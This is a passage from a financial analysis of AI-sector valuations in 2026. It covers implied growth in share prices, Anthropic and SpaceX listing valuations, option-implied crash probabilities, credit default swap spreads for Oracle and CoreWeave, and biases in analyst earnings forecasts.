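which gives a *q* of about 12%. An investor who thinks a funding stop is likelier than that should consider the shares overpriced. Unlike the 30% in the example of a share worth 150 or 50, the 12% is directly comparable with her own estimate, because the 10% return already pays her for bearing risk.

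The break-even chance of a funding stop depends heavily on how high profit would be if funding continued. If profit would reach $800 billion, the price is fair at a 23% chance of a stop. If it would reach only $600 billion, the price is too high whatever the chance of a stop, because the shares would be worth less than $4.49 trillion even if funding never stopped.

The price alone can't reveal the market's own view of the danger, because growth and the required return are unknown too. Suppose failure leaves shareholders with nothing, and otherwise profit grows from *E*₀ at a rate *g* for ten years:

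$$P = (1-q) \times \frac{m \times E_0 (1+g)^{10}}{(1+r)^{10}}$$

With a value of $4.49 trillion, a starting profit of $261 billion and a final multiple of 20, all of these combinations fit:

| Growth in profit | Required return | Chance of total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | 8% | 0% |
| 8.3% | 10% | 0% |
| 8.8% | 8% | 20% |
| 10.8% | 10% | 20% |

Investors who expect growth of 8% or 9% may require a return of 10% a year and ignore the risk of disaster, or they may require 8% and see a one-in-five chance of losing everything. To work out expected growth, the required return or the chance of disaster from a share price, an analyst has to get the other two from somewhere else.

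### Adding up what every company needs

The sales needed to justify share prices can be plausible for each company but impossible for all of them together. Suppose ten companies compete in one market, and each company's share price makes sense only if it wins 15% of customers' spending. Any one of them might manage it, but together they need 150%. The finance professors Bradford Cornell and Aswath Damodaran call this the "big market delusion", in which investors in each company see a huge market and forget that investors in its rivals are counting on the same customers.

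Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, applied the test to AI in his August 2026 slides *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* He put the combined value of companies selling AI products and services at $5 trillion, which he thought was probably too low. At a 20% profit margin, these companies would need yearly revenue of $5 trillion in ten years for investors to break even. If the market takes fifteen years to mature, they would need more than $8 trillion, because investors want a return for the extra five years.

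Five trillion dollars is about 4% of the world's current annual output. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at just over $40 billion in August 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or $67 billion annualized. Other companies sell AI too, but these two leading labs together had about 2% of the revenue that Damodaran's calculation requires.

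His total depends heavily on the multiple of profit that investors will pay in year ten. At a required return of 10%, it implies a multiple of about 13. If the multiple is 20 instead, the companies need about $3.2 trillion.

Companies need less profit to repay their investment in data centres than to justify their share prices, which also include expected profits from projects they haven't started. If spending rises steadily along the path in Goldman's model, it will total about $6.9 trillion from 2026 to 2031. If the equipment and buildings last six years, investors want a return of 10% a year, and running costs take 40% of revenue, each dollar spent must bring in 23 cents a year after running costs. Customers would then have to pay about $2.6 trillion in 2032, or $1.9 trillion if the equipment and buildings last ten years.

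Adding up companies' sales counts some of the same money more than once, as adding up their commitments does. A business pays an AI lab, which pays a cloud company, which pays Nvidia, so the right comparison is between what final customers pay and the costs and profits of the whole chain. At a 20% margin, Damodaran's $5 trillion in sales leaves $4 trillion for costs, which could include the $1.03 trillion of sales Nvidia needs.

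### SpaceX at its listing

Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.75 trillion. Morningstar's analysts put its intrinsic value at less than half that, or below $875 billion, according to the firm's *AI fueled the US market’s Q2 comeback*. The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026) put SpaceX's valuation at over 90 times revenue.

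A company priced at $1.75 trillion must earn an annual profit of $227 billion in ten years to give investors a 10% annual return, assuming its shares then trade at 20 times earnings. At a 25% profit margin, that requires $908 billion of annual revenue, up from less than $20 billion at the start.

Whether this is believable depends mostly on the size of the AI market. SpaceX's bankers estimated that xAI could sell into a $22 trillion market, and 5% of that would be $1.1 trillion, enough to support the price. Damodaran called the figure "more hallucination than estimate". If the market turns out to be $5 trillion, a 5% share would bring in $250 billion, little more than a quarter of what is needed to support the price.

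### Why estimates for Anthropic differ tenfold

Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each when it went public in November 2026. The price rose to $97 on the first day, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026).

Analysts had already published very different valuations. Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, describes the valuations by the research firm New Constructs. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, gives three cases for the data company PitchBook. Damodaran's estimate of $1.48 trillion comes from a report on 金融界.

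| Estimate | Value | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| New Constructs, lowest case | $144 billion | Growth slows to 20% a year from 2028; margin rises to 20% over ten years |
| Rolfes, bear case | $180–290 billion | Revenue of $150–200 billion in 2030; gross margin below 35% |
| Rolfes, base case | $550–875 billion | Revenue of $250–350 billion in 2030; gross margin of 40–50% |
| New Constructs, middle case | $1.1 trillion | Growth of 36% a year |
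| Rolfes, bull case | $1.15–1.65 trillion | Revenue of $400–500 billion in 2030; gross margin of at least 55% |
| Damodaran | $1.48 trillion | Revenue near $1 trillion in 2036; operating margin of 27.5% |

Some of the disagreement is about margins, or how much of each sale Anthropic could keep as profit. New Constructs and Damodaran both worked back from $2 trillion, the price suggested in reports before the listing. New Constructs calculated that Anthropic would need $3.6 trillion of revenue in 2035, while Damodaran got about $1.2 trillion in ten years. But New Constructs assumed an after-tax margin of 10% and Damodaran assumed 30%, so both estimates imply about $360 billion of annual profit.

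Fortune (2026) applied the average earnings multiples of the Nasdaq 100, a technology-dominated index of large companies, to the same $2 trillion and got a far smaller requirement of $59–79 billion. That is the profit Anthropic would need now to look normally priced, whereas the $360 billion is what it would need a decade later for buyers at $2 trillion to earn their return.

Differences in the required return and the forecast horizon explain much of the gap between PitchBook and Damodaran. Rolfes used a 12% cost of equity and assumed that cash would grow 3% a year in the long run. Damodaran used a 9.74% cost of capital. If cash grows 3% a year after year ten in both cases, the same cash from those later years is worth 64% more today at Damodaran's rate. The revenue forecasts are closer than they look, because a company on Rolfes's base path would reach Damodaran's $1 trillion in 2036 if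 its revenue grew 19–26% a year after 2030.

New Constructs' lowest case has Anthropic earning $89 billion in 2035, a quarter of the profit needed to justify a $2 trillion price, yet it values the company at only a fourteenth of that price. The lower profit explains only part of the gap. The rest probably comes from losses and investment in the early years and from slower growth at the end. The short formula leaves these out because it uses only the final profit figure, which is a weakness when a company is still losing money.

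Next year's revenue matters just as much for a company growing this fast. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) assumes a price of $2 trillion and calculates the buyer's return instead. If next year's revenue is about $82 billion and later growth matches Alphabet's best decade, the buyer earns 2.2–4.5% a year, less than on a government bond. With revenue of $193 billion next year, the return is 11.4–13.9%. At a price of $1.3 trillion, the return would be four or five percentage points a year higher in either case. Euronext carried a Reuters report that the valuation rested on forecast revenue of $190–200 billion in 2028, about a year later than the higher-revenue case assumes.

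Past growth is a poor guide to which path is more likely. Rolfes calculated that the $965 billion valuation of May 2026 required revenue to grow 62–73% a year until 2030, a pace unprecedented at that scale. You and Bye found that OpenAI and Anthropic were already growing at least as fast as any company of their size ever had. But Damodaran (2026) notes in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, as OpenAI gained market share, computing capacity ran short and some customers moved to cheaper open-source models.

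Reports of Anthropic's price differ. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, says the prospectus yielded two valuations, $1 trillion and $1.3 trillion. Phalippou (2026), in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, gives the top of the target range as $1.4 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares the company may have to issue later. An estimate of value can be compared with a price only if both count the same shares.

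Phalippou thinks the exercise is close to guesswork, because nobody knows what the AI industry will look like in five years. He suggests that the difference between a $1 trillion and a $1.5 trillion valuation probably comes from assuming 3% or 3.5% growth forever. But at Damodaran's cost of capital, that change adds only about 8% to the final value. The big differences come from margins, market size and the required return, which investors can at least debate using evidence.

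### The value of growth options

Defenders of high prices reply that these calculations leave out growth options, the chances to enter new businesses later if they look promising. Economics Online's *Real Options Theory* argues that much of the value of a company like Anthropic lies in such chances, and that discounted cash flow analysis is the wrong tool for measuring it.

Suppose an AI lab could spend 100 in three years' time to enter robotics. The business would then be worth 180 if the technology works, which has a 30% chance, and 20 if it doesn't. Its average value is 68, so a firm that had to commit now would lose 32 on average. But the lab can wait and invest only if the technology works, which gives it a 30% chance of gaining 80. Discounted at 10% a year for simplicity, this option is worth 18 today. Greater uncertainty makes the option more valuable, even though it makes an ordinary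 forecast less reliable. If the business would be worth either 227 or nothing, with the same probabilities, its average value would still be 68, but the option would be worth 29.

Wang and Chen accept that a price well above an analyst's estimate may only show that the estimate omits growth options. This is a serious objection to any claim that AI shares are overpriced. It is much more relevant to Anthropic and SpaceX than to Nvidia, whose March price required only moderate growth in its existing business.

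However, if every lab can enter robotics, competition will take most of the 80, so options have to pass the adding-up test too. An analyst who has already given weight to a best case, such as Damodaran's $1.5 trillion of revenue in 2036, has counted part of the option's value and shouldn't add it again. An option is also valuable only because its owner can decline to invest. By Singh's account, Anthropic has nearly $901 billion of infrastructure commitments. A company that has promised to pay for computing whether or not it needs it has given up some of that freedom.

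If Morningstar's analysts left growth options out of their estimate, those options had to be worth at least $875 billion to justify SpaceX's listing price. To supply that value, a single new business with a 20% chance of success would have to be worth about $4.4 trillion in today's money if it succeeded, nearly as much as Nvidia was worth in March.

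## Reading option and credit prices for signs of fear

Investors can't separate the likelihood of a loss from its size using a share price alone. The prices of options and credit contracts reveal more because these contracts pay out only in particular outcomes.

A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on or before a set date. The table shows what puts with strikes of 100 and 60 would cost, ignoring interest, under each of the three combinations that fitted the earlier share price of 120.

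| Value in success | Value in failure | Chance of failure | Put at 100 | Put at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 30% | 15.0 | 3.0 |
| 180 | 50 | 46% | 23.1 | 4.6 |
| 150 | 20 | 23% | 18.5 | 9.2 |

If the two puts cost 15 and 3, only the first row fits. With two outcomes, two put prices are enough to identify the right row.

### Turning put prices into odds

Real shares have far more than two possible outcomes, but exchanges list options at many strikes. These are invented prices for one-year puts on an index at 100.

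| Strike | Price of the put | Implied volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0 | 20% |
| 90 | 4.6 | 23% |
| 80 | 2.5 | 26% |
| 70 | 1.3 | 29% |
| 60 | 0.6 | 32% |

Implied volatility is the volatility at which the standard Black–Scholes formula gives the option's market price. It would be the same at every strike if investors thought big falls were as rare as the formula assumes. Its rise at lower strikes is called skew. At a volatility of 20%, the put with a strike of 60 would cost about 0.03, so buyers are paying more than 20 times that for protection against a crash.

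Buying the put at 70 and selling the put at 60 costs 0.7. The pair pays 10 if the index ends below 60, nothing if it ends above 70, and part of the 10 in between. The cost therefore implies about a 7% chance that the index ends below 65. The puts at 80 and 70 imply a 12% chance that it ends below 75, so the implied chance that it ends between 65 and 75 is 5%.

Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed in 1978 that the same calculation, with strikes ever closer together, gives the whole range of odds:

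$$F(K) = e^{r_f T}\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial K} \qquad\qquad f(K) = e^{r_f T}\,\frac{\partial^2 P}{\partial K^2}$$

*P* is the price of a put with strike *K* that expires in *T* years, and *r_f* is the safe interest rate. *F* is the chance that the index ends below *K*, and *f* is how the probability is spread across the index's possible final levels.

Small errors in the prices can change the estimated odds a great deal. If the put at 70 rarely trades and its last price was 1.5 instead of 1.3, the estimated chance of ending between 65 and 75 drops from 5% to 1%. Analysts therefore fit a smooth curve through the prices, and the estimated odds of an extreme crash depend partly on the curve they choose.

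### Why the crash odds overstate the danger

The probabilities from option prices are risk-neutral, so they usually exceed the true chance of a crash. Suppose investors value money twice as highly when the index ends below 75. If the true chance of that is *p*, the 12% satisfies

$$0.12 = \frac{2p}{2p + (1 - p)}$$

which gives a *p* of 6.4%. Nobody can observe the factor of two directly, so nobody can make this correction precisely.

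The uncorrected number is still useful as a ceiling on the market's actual estimate of the risk, because investors normally pay extra for crash protection. An investor who puts the chance of a fall below 75 at 20%, against the 12% implied by option prices, is clearly more worried than the market, but one who puts it at 9% can't tell whether she is more or less worried. An investor who uses risk-neutral odds in a valuation should discount at the safe interest rate, because a higher required return would count the same risk twice.

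Most options also expire too soon to cover the main AI risks. The VIX, the best-known measure of index volatility, uses S&P 500 options that expire in about a month. A reading of 20 means annualized volatility of 20%, or a typical move of about 5.8% in a month. If investors saw a 30% chance of AI demand failing, spread evenly over ten years, the chance in any one month would be about 0.3%, so the VIX could stay low even if investors took the danger seriously.

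### Whether AI shares would fall together

An investor who holds shares in ten AI companies cares whether they would all fall at once, which can't be learned from options on the individual shares. In a simple example, ten companies of equal size each trade at 100, with a 20% risk-neutral chance of dropping to 50 and an 80% chance of rising to 112.5. A put on any one of them costs the same whether or not the others would fall with it.

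A put on a fund that holds all ten companies has a strike of 70. If the companies can only fail together, the put has a 20% chance of paying 20 and is worth 4. If their failures are unrelated, the put pays only when at least seven fail in the same period, so it is worth almost nothing.

Implied correlation applies this comparison to real option prices. It is the average correlation between shares that would reconcile the implied volatility of an index with those of its members:

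$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_I^2 - \sum w_i^2\sigma_i^2}{\left(\sum w_i\sigma_i\right)^2 - \sum w_i^2\sigma_i^2}$$

Here σ_I is the index's implied volatility, and *w_i* and σ_i are each member's weight and implied volatility. If an index has ten equally weighted members, each with an implied volatility of 45%, and its own implied volatility is 30%, the implied correlation is 0.38. If the index's implied volatility is 40% instead, the implied correlation is 0.77, and the ten members offer much less diversification.

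If money moves out of AI shares and into banks and drugmakers, implied correlation for the whole S&P 500 can fall even while AI shares drop together. Comparing options on a semiconductor fund with options on the chipmakers it holds is a better guide to a joint fall in chip shares. Investors also tend to hedge with index puts rather than puts on each company, which raises the index's implied volatility and makes implied correlation overstate how closely shares will move together. The usual calculation uses strikes near the current price, so it mostly reflects ordinary conditions. Puts with low strikes are more relevant to a crash, but fewer of them trade.

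### Using options to test for a bubble

Some researchers have tried to detect bubbles directly from option prices. They define a share's fundamental value as the average of what it will pay, weighted by risk-neutral probabilities, and a bubble as any price above that value. *Detecting asset price bubbles using deep learning* (2022) and *Asset Price Bubbles* (2018) use a version of this definition in which the price is a "strict local martingale". Such a share is a fair bet for anyone who will sell if it reaches a fixed ceiling, however high. Without a ceiling, its average future value is below today's price, because part of the price depends on ever larger and rarer gains.

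Suppose interest rates are zero and a share that pays no dividends costs 120, but its risk-neutral average value in a year is 110. The bubble is the difference of 10. A put never pays more than its strike, so enormous gains in the share price don't affect its value. A call, which gives the right to buy at the strike, has no upper limit on its payoff, so its price can include the bubble. Researchers can therefore estimate the odds from put prices and check whether calls cost more than those odds justify. *Strict local martingales and bubbles* (2011) sets out the theory, including which options keep their usual valuation formulas when the share has a bubble.

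*Asset Price Bubbles* builds its indicator from the buying and selling quotes for puts and calls, while earlier tests by Robert Jarrow, Philip Protter and their colleagues used the history of the share price. The indicator relies on a model in which volatility changes at random. In a simple version of that model, a share has a bubble if its volatility tends to rise with its price. The 2022 paper applies machine learning to call prices.

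Nicola Fusari, Jarrow and Sujan Lamichhane compared puts and calls from 2014 to 2018, long before the AI boom. They found frequent bubbles in Amazon and Facebook (now Meta), but none in the S&P 500 or the Nasdaq 100. Sarkar and Wells cite option-based research in their 2026 study of AI shares, but their own test uses share prices. They put Amazon's value at $2.3 trillion in March 2026, more than twice its peak in the years Fusari's team studied. A bubble in this technical sense is therefore a poor signal of when to sell.

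The method can also miss what most people mean by a bubble. If investors in both shares and options are too optimistic about AI revenue, put and call prices will be consistent with each other and the test won't detect a bubble. A positive result is also uncertain, because it depends on extreme gains beyond the highest traded strike, where researchers have to rely on a model. The joint hypothesis problem therefore remains.

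### From a credit spread to a chance of default

A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower failing to pay its debts. The buyer pays a yearly premium, quoted in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the amount insured. If the borrower defaults, the seller covers the part of the debt that lenders don't recover.

The premium is fair when it equals the payout the seller should expect each year. If *s* is the premium, *h* the yearly chance of default and *R* the share of the debt that lenders recover, then

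$$s \approx h \times (1 - R) \qquad\text{so}\qquad h \approx \frac{s}{1 - R}$$

A premium of 150 basis points with 40% recovery implies a default chance of 1.5% / 0.6, or 2.5% a year. The chance of surviving five years is 0.975⁵, or 88%, so the chance of default within that time is about 12%. The same formula works for a bond if *s* is its credit spread, the extra yield over safe government debt. These probabilities are also risk-neutral.

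The price of credit default swaps, which insure lenders against default, rose sharply for AI borrowers in the autumn of 2026. Hedgeweek's *AI debt concerns fuel surge in credit default swap trading* gives October prices for five companies, including CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. For later dates, *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (Prior, 2026) reports a record price for CoreWeave, and BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* reports one for Oracle. The table assumes that lenders recover 40% of what they are owed after a default, and it compounds the default risk quarterly because swap buyers pay quarterly.

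| Borrower | Date in 2026 | Five-year swap, basis points | Implied default chance per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | October | 101 | 1.7% | 8% |
| Meta | October | 108 | 1.8% | 9% |
| SpaceX | October | 226 | 3.8% | 17% |
| Oracle | October | 322 | 5.4% | 24% |
| Oracle | 4 December | 385 | 6.4% | 28% |
| CoreWeave | October | 1,090 | 18.2% | 61% |
| CoreWeave | 25 November | 1,314 | 21.9% | 68% |

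The recovery rate is a convention, and changing it changes the implied chance of default. Oracle's December premium implies a 21% chance of default over five years if lenders would recover only 20% of what they are owed, and a 39% chance if they would recover 60%. Recovery is especially hard to guess for data-centre debt, because it depends on how fast the chips lose value and whether another tenant wants the building.

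Credit prices can also provide an estimate of Nvidia's default risk, which the reverse valuation lacked. If Nvidia's October premium applied for ten years, it would imply about a 16% chance of default over that period, and the true chance would normally be lower. The 20% chance of total loss in some of the earlier combinations therefore looks too high, at least if total loss means bankruptcy. Shareholders could still lose most of their money without Nvidia missing a debt payment.

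### What lenders charge Oracle and CoreWeave

Oracle's October premium was more than double its level at the start of the year. By 4 December S&P Global rated Oracle's debt BBB−, one notch above junk, and 信報財經新聞's *AI丨甲骨文信用風險指標升至新高 股價瀉逾9%* reported a record yield of 8.91% on the company's 2036 bonds. That is about four percentage points more than ten-year US government bonds yielded a month earlier, close to the 3.85 points on the swap. Because the two figures are similar, the premium is less likely to have been caused by something peculiar to the swap market.

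CoreWeave's credit default swaps peaked above 1,140 basis points in mid-October, according to *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026). An S&P Global analyst cited there considers 1,000 or more a general sign of distress. At this level, buyers pay part of the cost upfront. Insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt cost $1.82 million upfront, plus $500,000 a year, or 5% of the amount insured. The yearly payments stop if CoreWeave defaults, so at the default risk implied by these prices, they would last about three years on average. Spread over that time, the upfront payment adds about 5.9% a year, for a total of 10.9%, or 1,090 basis points.

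CoreWeave's bonds fell too. The bonds it sold in June at a yield of 9.675% yielded about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Owen reported that the yield on its 2032 bond passed 16% in early November. At that yield, the bond, which has a 9.625% coupon, would cost roughly 77 cents per dollar of face value.

Lenders had been much more relaxed a few months earlier. In June the developer Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds at 7% to build a data centre for CoreWeave, compared with 10% in November 2025 (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). Credit prices can change as suddenly as share prices, so the low yields in June were poor evidence that the risk was small.

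Credit markets as a whole also showed little fear in the spring. In late April, the Federal Reserve found that spreads on corporate bonds were low by historical standards. Spreads on loans to heavily indebted companies had risen but were still below their median. Broad credit indices did not reveal the pressure on particular AI borrowers.

### Who is buying the protection

Default risk is only part of what these premiums measure. Most hyperscalers are rated A or AA, and historically well under 1% of companies with those ratings have defaulted within five years, according to IESE Insight, published by a Spanish business school. Meta's 9% is many times that. Some of the gap may reflect a real change in Meta's risk, and some is the usual extra charge for bearing losses in bad times.

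The supply of debt also affects credit prices. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) partly attributes the rise in hyperscalers' swap premiums to the amount they were borrowing. IESE Insight similarly says that Alphabet and Meta had to pay lenders extra because so much AI debt was for sale. Investors who already own a lot of one company's debt want more yield, or insurance, before they buy more, even if their view of the company hasn't changed. If 30 of Meta's 108 basis points came from the supply of debt, its implied default chance would fall from 1.8% to 1.3% a year.

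Hedgeweek reports that equity investors have been buying swaps to hedge technology shares because they are cheaper than puts. Weekly trading in swaps on seven large technology companies rose from less than $2 billion in July to more than $9 billion in September. A rise in Oracle's swap premium may therefore reflect fear about share prices, so an analyst shouldn't treat it as fully independent evidence that shareholders are too calm.

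Swap trading is also concentrated and new. *AI has taken over the CDS market* (St. Clair, 2026) attributes its rise to just a few companies. Most of the largest US companies had no actively traded swaps until late 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Mega-cap CDS market is new, and it's already flashing a warning* (2026). The article argues that credit traders tend to spot trouble before shareholders do. That may be true in general, but about a year of prices is far too little to test it for these companies.

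### When shares and credit disagree

Lenders and shareholders have different claims on a company, so news that is good for one can be bad for the other. Suppose a company owes 100, and its business will be worth either 150 or 250 with equal probability. Lenders are certain to get their 100, and the shares are worth the average of 50 and 150, which is also 100.

The company then makes a bigger bet on AI that leaves the business worth either 80 or 320. Its average value is still 200. But lenders now get only 80 in the bad outcome, so the debt is worth 90. The shares are worth the average of 0 and 220, or 110. The shares have risen by 10% and the credit spread has widened, and both prices are correct. Goldman Sachs described AI lending as "concentration without the upside", according to FXStreet (2026), because bondholders face the same concentrated risks without a share of the gains.

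The reverse can happen if a company sells new shares to pay off debt. Lenders are safer, but existing shareholders may lose if the new shares are sold cheaply.

In late November, credit spreads on some AI borrowers widened while share prices were reportedly recovering from the month's sell-off. On 25 November, the day CoreWeave's swaps reached their record, Oracle's rose 17 basis points to 356, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026). Investors may have become more hopeful about AI overall but more worried about the companies that had borrowed most to build it. Comparing Oracle's swaps with the S&P 500 can't show whether this happened, because the index contains hundreds of companies with little debt. The swaps should be compared with Oracle's own shares.

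Oracle's shares and credit fell together on 4 December, after reports that OpenAI's revenue was almost 20% below target. The premium on Oracle's credit default swaps rose 21 basis points, and its shares lost 7.8%. If creditors would recover 40% of their money in a default, the higher premium raises the implied chance of default over five years from about 26% to 28%. If default left shareholders with nothing and no other outcome changed, the shares should have lost only about 2%. Most of the fall must therefore reflect lower expected profits if Oracle avoids default, or a higher required return. The Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞) likewise reported that Oracle's sales over the next year were at little risk, but that its $225 billion target for fiscal 2030 looked more doubtful.

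CoreWeave's shares and debt also fell together in October. The shares lost 25% in the week its credit swaps passed 1,000 basis points, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points* (2026). When a company is this close to distress, shareholders and lenders both worry about whether it can pay its debts. Managers replied that CoreWeave's $104 billion order backlog could cover its debt commitments, though part of that revenue depends on the company having enough capacity and delivering the service.

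### Loans with no market price

Much of the debt that funds data centres never trades. Hyperscalers have used off-balance-sheet deals with private credit firms, which lend money from funds and insurers. Officials at the Bank for International Settlements warned in March that these deals tie these lenders more closely to the hyperscalers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). The lender usually estimates the value of a private loan itself, so a steady value may only mean that the lender hasn't changed its estimate.

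An analyst can roughly correct a fund's valuation of a loan using a similar borrower's public bonds. Suppose a five-year loan pays 7% interest a year and the fund values it at 100, but comparable bonds now yield 15%. At that yield the loan is worth about 73. Better collateral may justify a higher price, but the fund should be able to explain the gap. The fall in CoreWeave's bonds raised this problem for private lenders in October, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026).

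A rush to withdraw money from a private fund can also show that investors distrust the fund's stated value, though some may simply need the cash. If a fund redeems shares at 100 when its loans are worth 73, investors who leave first are overpaid at the expense of those who stay. In early 2026, investors worried about loan quality asked for more of their money back from some business development companies whose shares don't trade on an exchange, and the Federal Reserve found that some of these companies limited withdrawals.

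## Using analyst forecasts and investor opinion

"Consensus" has two meanings in arguments about AI shares. It can mean the consensus estimate, which is the average or median of analysts' published profit forecasts, or it can mean what most investors think about a question such as whether AI shares are overpriced. The two can conflict. In late 2026, analysts forecast record profits for the following year, while fund managers named an AI bubble as the biggest danger to markets.

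### How far year-ahead forecasts miss

At the end of each year, FactSet adds up analysts' median earnings forecasts for S&P 500 companies, and later compares the total with what the companies earned. Butters (2025), in *Are Industry Analysts Overestimating S&P 500 EPS For 2026?*, found that the forecasts for 2000 to 2024 were 6.2% too high on average, and too high in 17 of the 25 years. A year later, FactSet put the 25-year average at 5.9%, with forecasts too high in 16 years, according to MarketWatch.

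Four years account for almost all of the average error. Forecasts exceeded actual earnings by 36% in 2001, 43% in 2008, 29% in 2009 and 27% in 2020. Without those years, Butters gets an average error of 0.9%. Yardeni (2026), in *Are Analysts Irrationally Exuberant About Both Tech and Non-Tech Earnings?*, likewise says that analysts are fairly accurate over the next 52 weeks but fail to predict recessions and then rush to cut their forecasts.

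Butters treats the four years as unusual and links the 2001 miss to the September attacks. But the US recession had begun that March, and telecom companies were already cutting their orders for equipment. Excluding 2001 would be a particular mistake for anyone worried about an AI slump, because the previous boom in technology investment collapsed that year.

Analysts can also be too cautious in a boom. They began 2026 expecting the index to earn $311.30 a share, according to *Earnings Insight* (Butters, 2026). By early December it was on course for $367.07, so the forecast was about 15% too low. The table adjusts the 2027 forecast of $427.70 for past errors, measured as a share of actual earnings. The last column divides the index's level on 6 November, 7,377, by each adjusted forecast.

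| If the forecast misses as in | Error | 2027 earnings | Change from 2026 | Price / 2027 earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | −15% | $504 | +37% | 14.6 |
| An average year, without the worst four | +0.9% | $424 | +15% | 17.4 |
| An average year, all 25 included | +5.9% | $404 | +10% | 18.3 |
| 2001 | +36% | $314 | −14% | 23.5 |
| 2008 | +43% | $299 | −19% | 24.7 |

So $427.70 is a reasonable guess for a year without a recession. It is no help in judging whether there will be one.

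### Incentives and company guidance

Many analysts have reason to be optimistic because they work for banks that also help companies sell shares and bonds, and they need company managers to take their calls. Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik showed in 2003 that, among equally accurate analysts, those whose forecasts were higher than their colleagues' were more likely to move to a better job. Accuracy mattered less to the careers of analysts covering companies whose shares their own bank had sold.

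These incentives can also favour low forecasts. Managers like to beat expectations when they report results, so a company may encourage analysts to aim low. Analysts start high and trim their forecasts during the year until they are easy to reach. This explains why forecasts are usually too high a year ahead even though most companies beat the final estimate.

In 2026 analysts broke this habit and raised their second-quarter estimates by 3.4% during the quarter, from $78.84 to $81.54 (Butters, 2026, *Analysts Made Largest Increases to Quarterly EPS Estimates for S&P 500 Companies*). A beat as small as the third quarter's 2.7% is weaker evidence of trouble when analysts have been raising their estimates than when they have been cutting them.

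Analysts rely heavily on guidance, a company's own forecast of its results. FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) reports that 77 companies in the S&P 500 issued positive revenue guidance for the first quarter of 2026, the most since records began in 2006, and that 47 of them were in information technology. If forty analysts all start from Nvidia's guidance, their average is much closer to one opinion than to forty independent ones. Nvidia's guidance depends on what cloud companies have told it they plan to buy, so forecasts for Nvidia and its suppliers can agree because they rest on the same spending plans.

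Analysts' price targets add little to this. A target is usually a profit forecast multiplied by a P/E, so any error in the forecast carries over into the target. According to FactSet, targets for the S&P 500 were too high by an average of 5.9% from 2005 to 2024, which happens to match the later figure for earnings. The targets set at the end of 2024 were slightly too low.

### What an average forecast leaves out

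FactSet builds its index forecast from the median estimate for each company, so the forecast can leave out a minority view, even if some analysts hold that view about every AI company. Suppose ten analysts cover a chipmaker. Seven expect it to earn $40 a share, and three expect $5 because they think its main customer will run out of money. The mean is $29.50, but the median is $40, as it would be without the three pessimists.

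Agreement among analysts doesn't mean a company is safe either. If all ten analysts see an 80% chance that the company earns 100 and a 20% chance that it earns 40, the expected profit is 88. But if each analyst publishes the most likely figure, all ten will forecast 100. The forecasts then show no disagreement, yet they are 14% above the expected profit. An investor who uses 100 in a valuation has to account for the bad outcome somewhere else.

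The range of analysts' forecasts is worth checking as well as the average. Karl Diether, Christopher Malloy and Anna Scherbina found in 2002 that the US shares analysts disagreed about most later returned about nine percentage points a year less than those they agreed about most. The effect was strongest in small companies, so it is less relevant to Nvidia than to a newly listed cloud start-up.

### Forecasts of growth over several years

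Most of a growth company's value depends on profits well beyond next year, and analysts have a worse record of forecasting those. Rafael La Porta showed in 1996 that shares with the fastest forecast long-term growth did much worse than those with the slowest. *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (2019), by Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, La Porta and Andrei Shleifer, found the same pattern in US shares from 1981 to 2015. The tenth of companies with the highest growth forecasts returned about 3% over the following year, compared with about 15% for the tenth with the lowest.

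Bordalo and colleagues think analysts overreact to news that is partly right. A company that has just grown fast really is likelier than others to become the next Google, but analysts treat a small chance as a much larger one. In simplified form,

$$\text{forecast} = \text{new} + \theta \times (\text{new} - \text{old})$$

where *old* and *new* are the growth rates that the evidence justified before and after the news, and θ is the strength of the overreaction. They estimate θ at about 0.9. If good results justify raising expected growth from 10% to 15% a year, analysts will forecast 15 + 0.9 × 5, or 19.5%. After five years at that rate, profit would be 21% higher than at 15%. Investors who believe the forecast and pay the usual multiple will overpay by about as much.

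La Porta found no sign that the low returns were due to fast-growing companies being safer, since their shares were if anything more volatile. But these results are averages over hundreds of companies, and some companies with high forecasts, such as Google, did become very successful. The results give an investor reason to mark down the long-term forecasts for AI companies as a group, but they don't show which company's forecast is wrong. They also don't apply to forecasts of next year's profits, which analysts underestimated in 2026.

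### Rising estimates and falling prices

EconoTimes put the S&P 500's gain for 2026 at 13.3% on 21 October. By 5 November the gain had shrunk to 7%, but forecast earnings were still 34% above their level at the start of the year.

Some of that 34% is a matter of the calendar. Forward earnings cover the next twelve months, so in January the figure is a forecast for 2026, and by November it is mostly a forecast for 2027. The 2026 figure rose from $311 to $367, or 18%. The other 14% comes mainly from moving the window into a year in which analysts expect higher profits:

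$$1.34 \approx 1.18 \times 1.14$$

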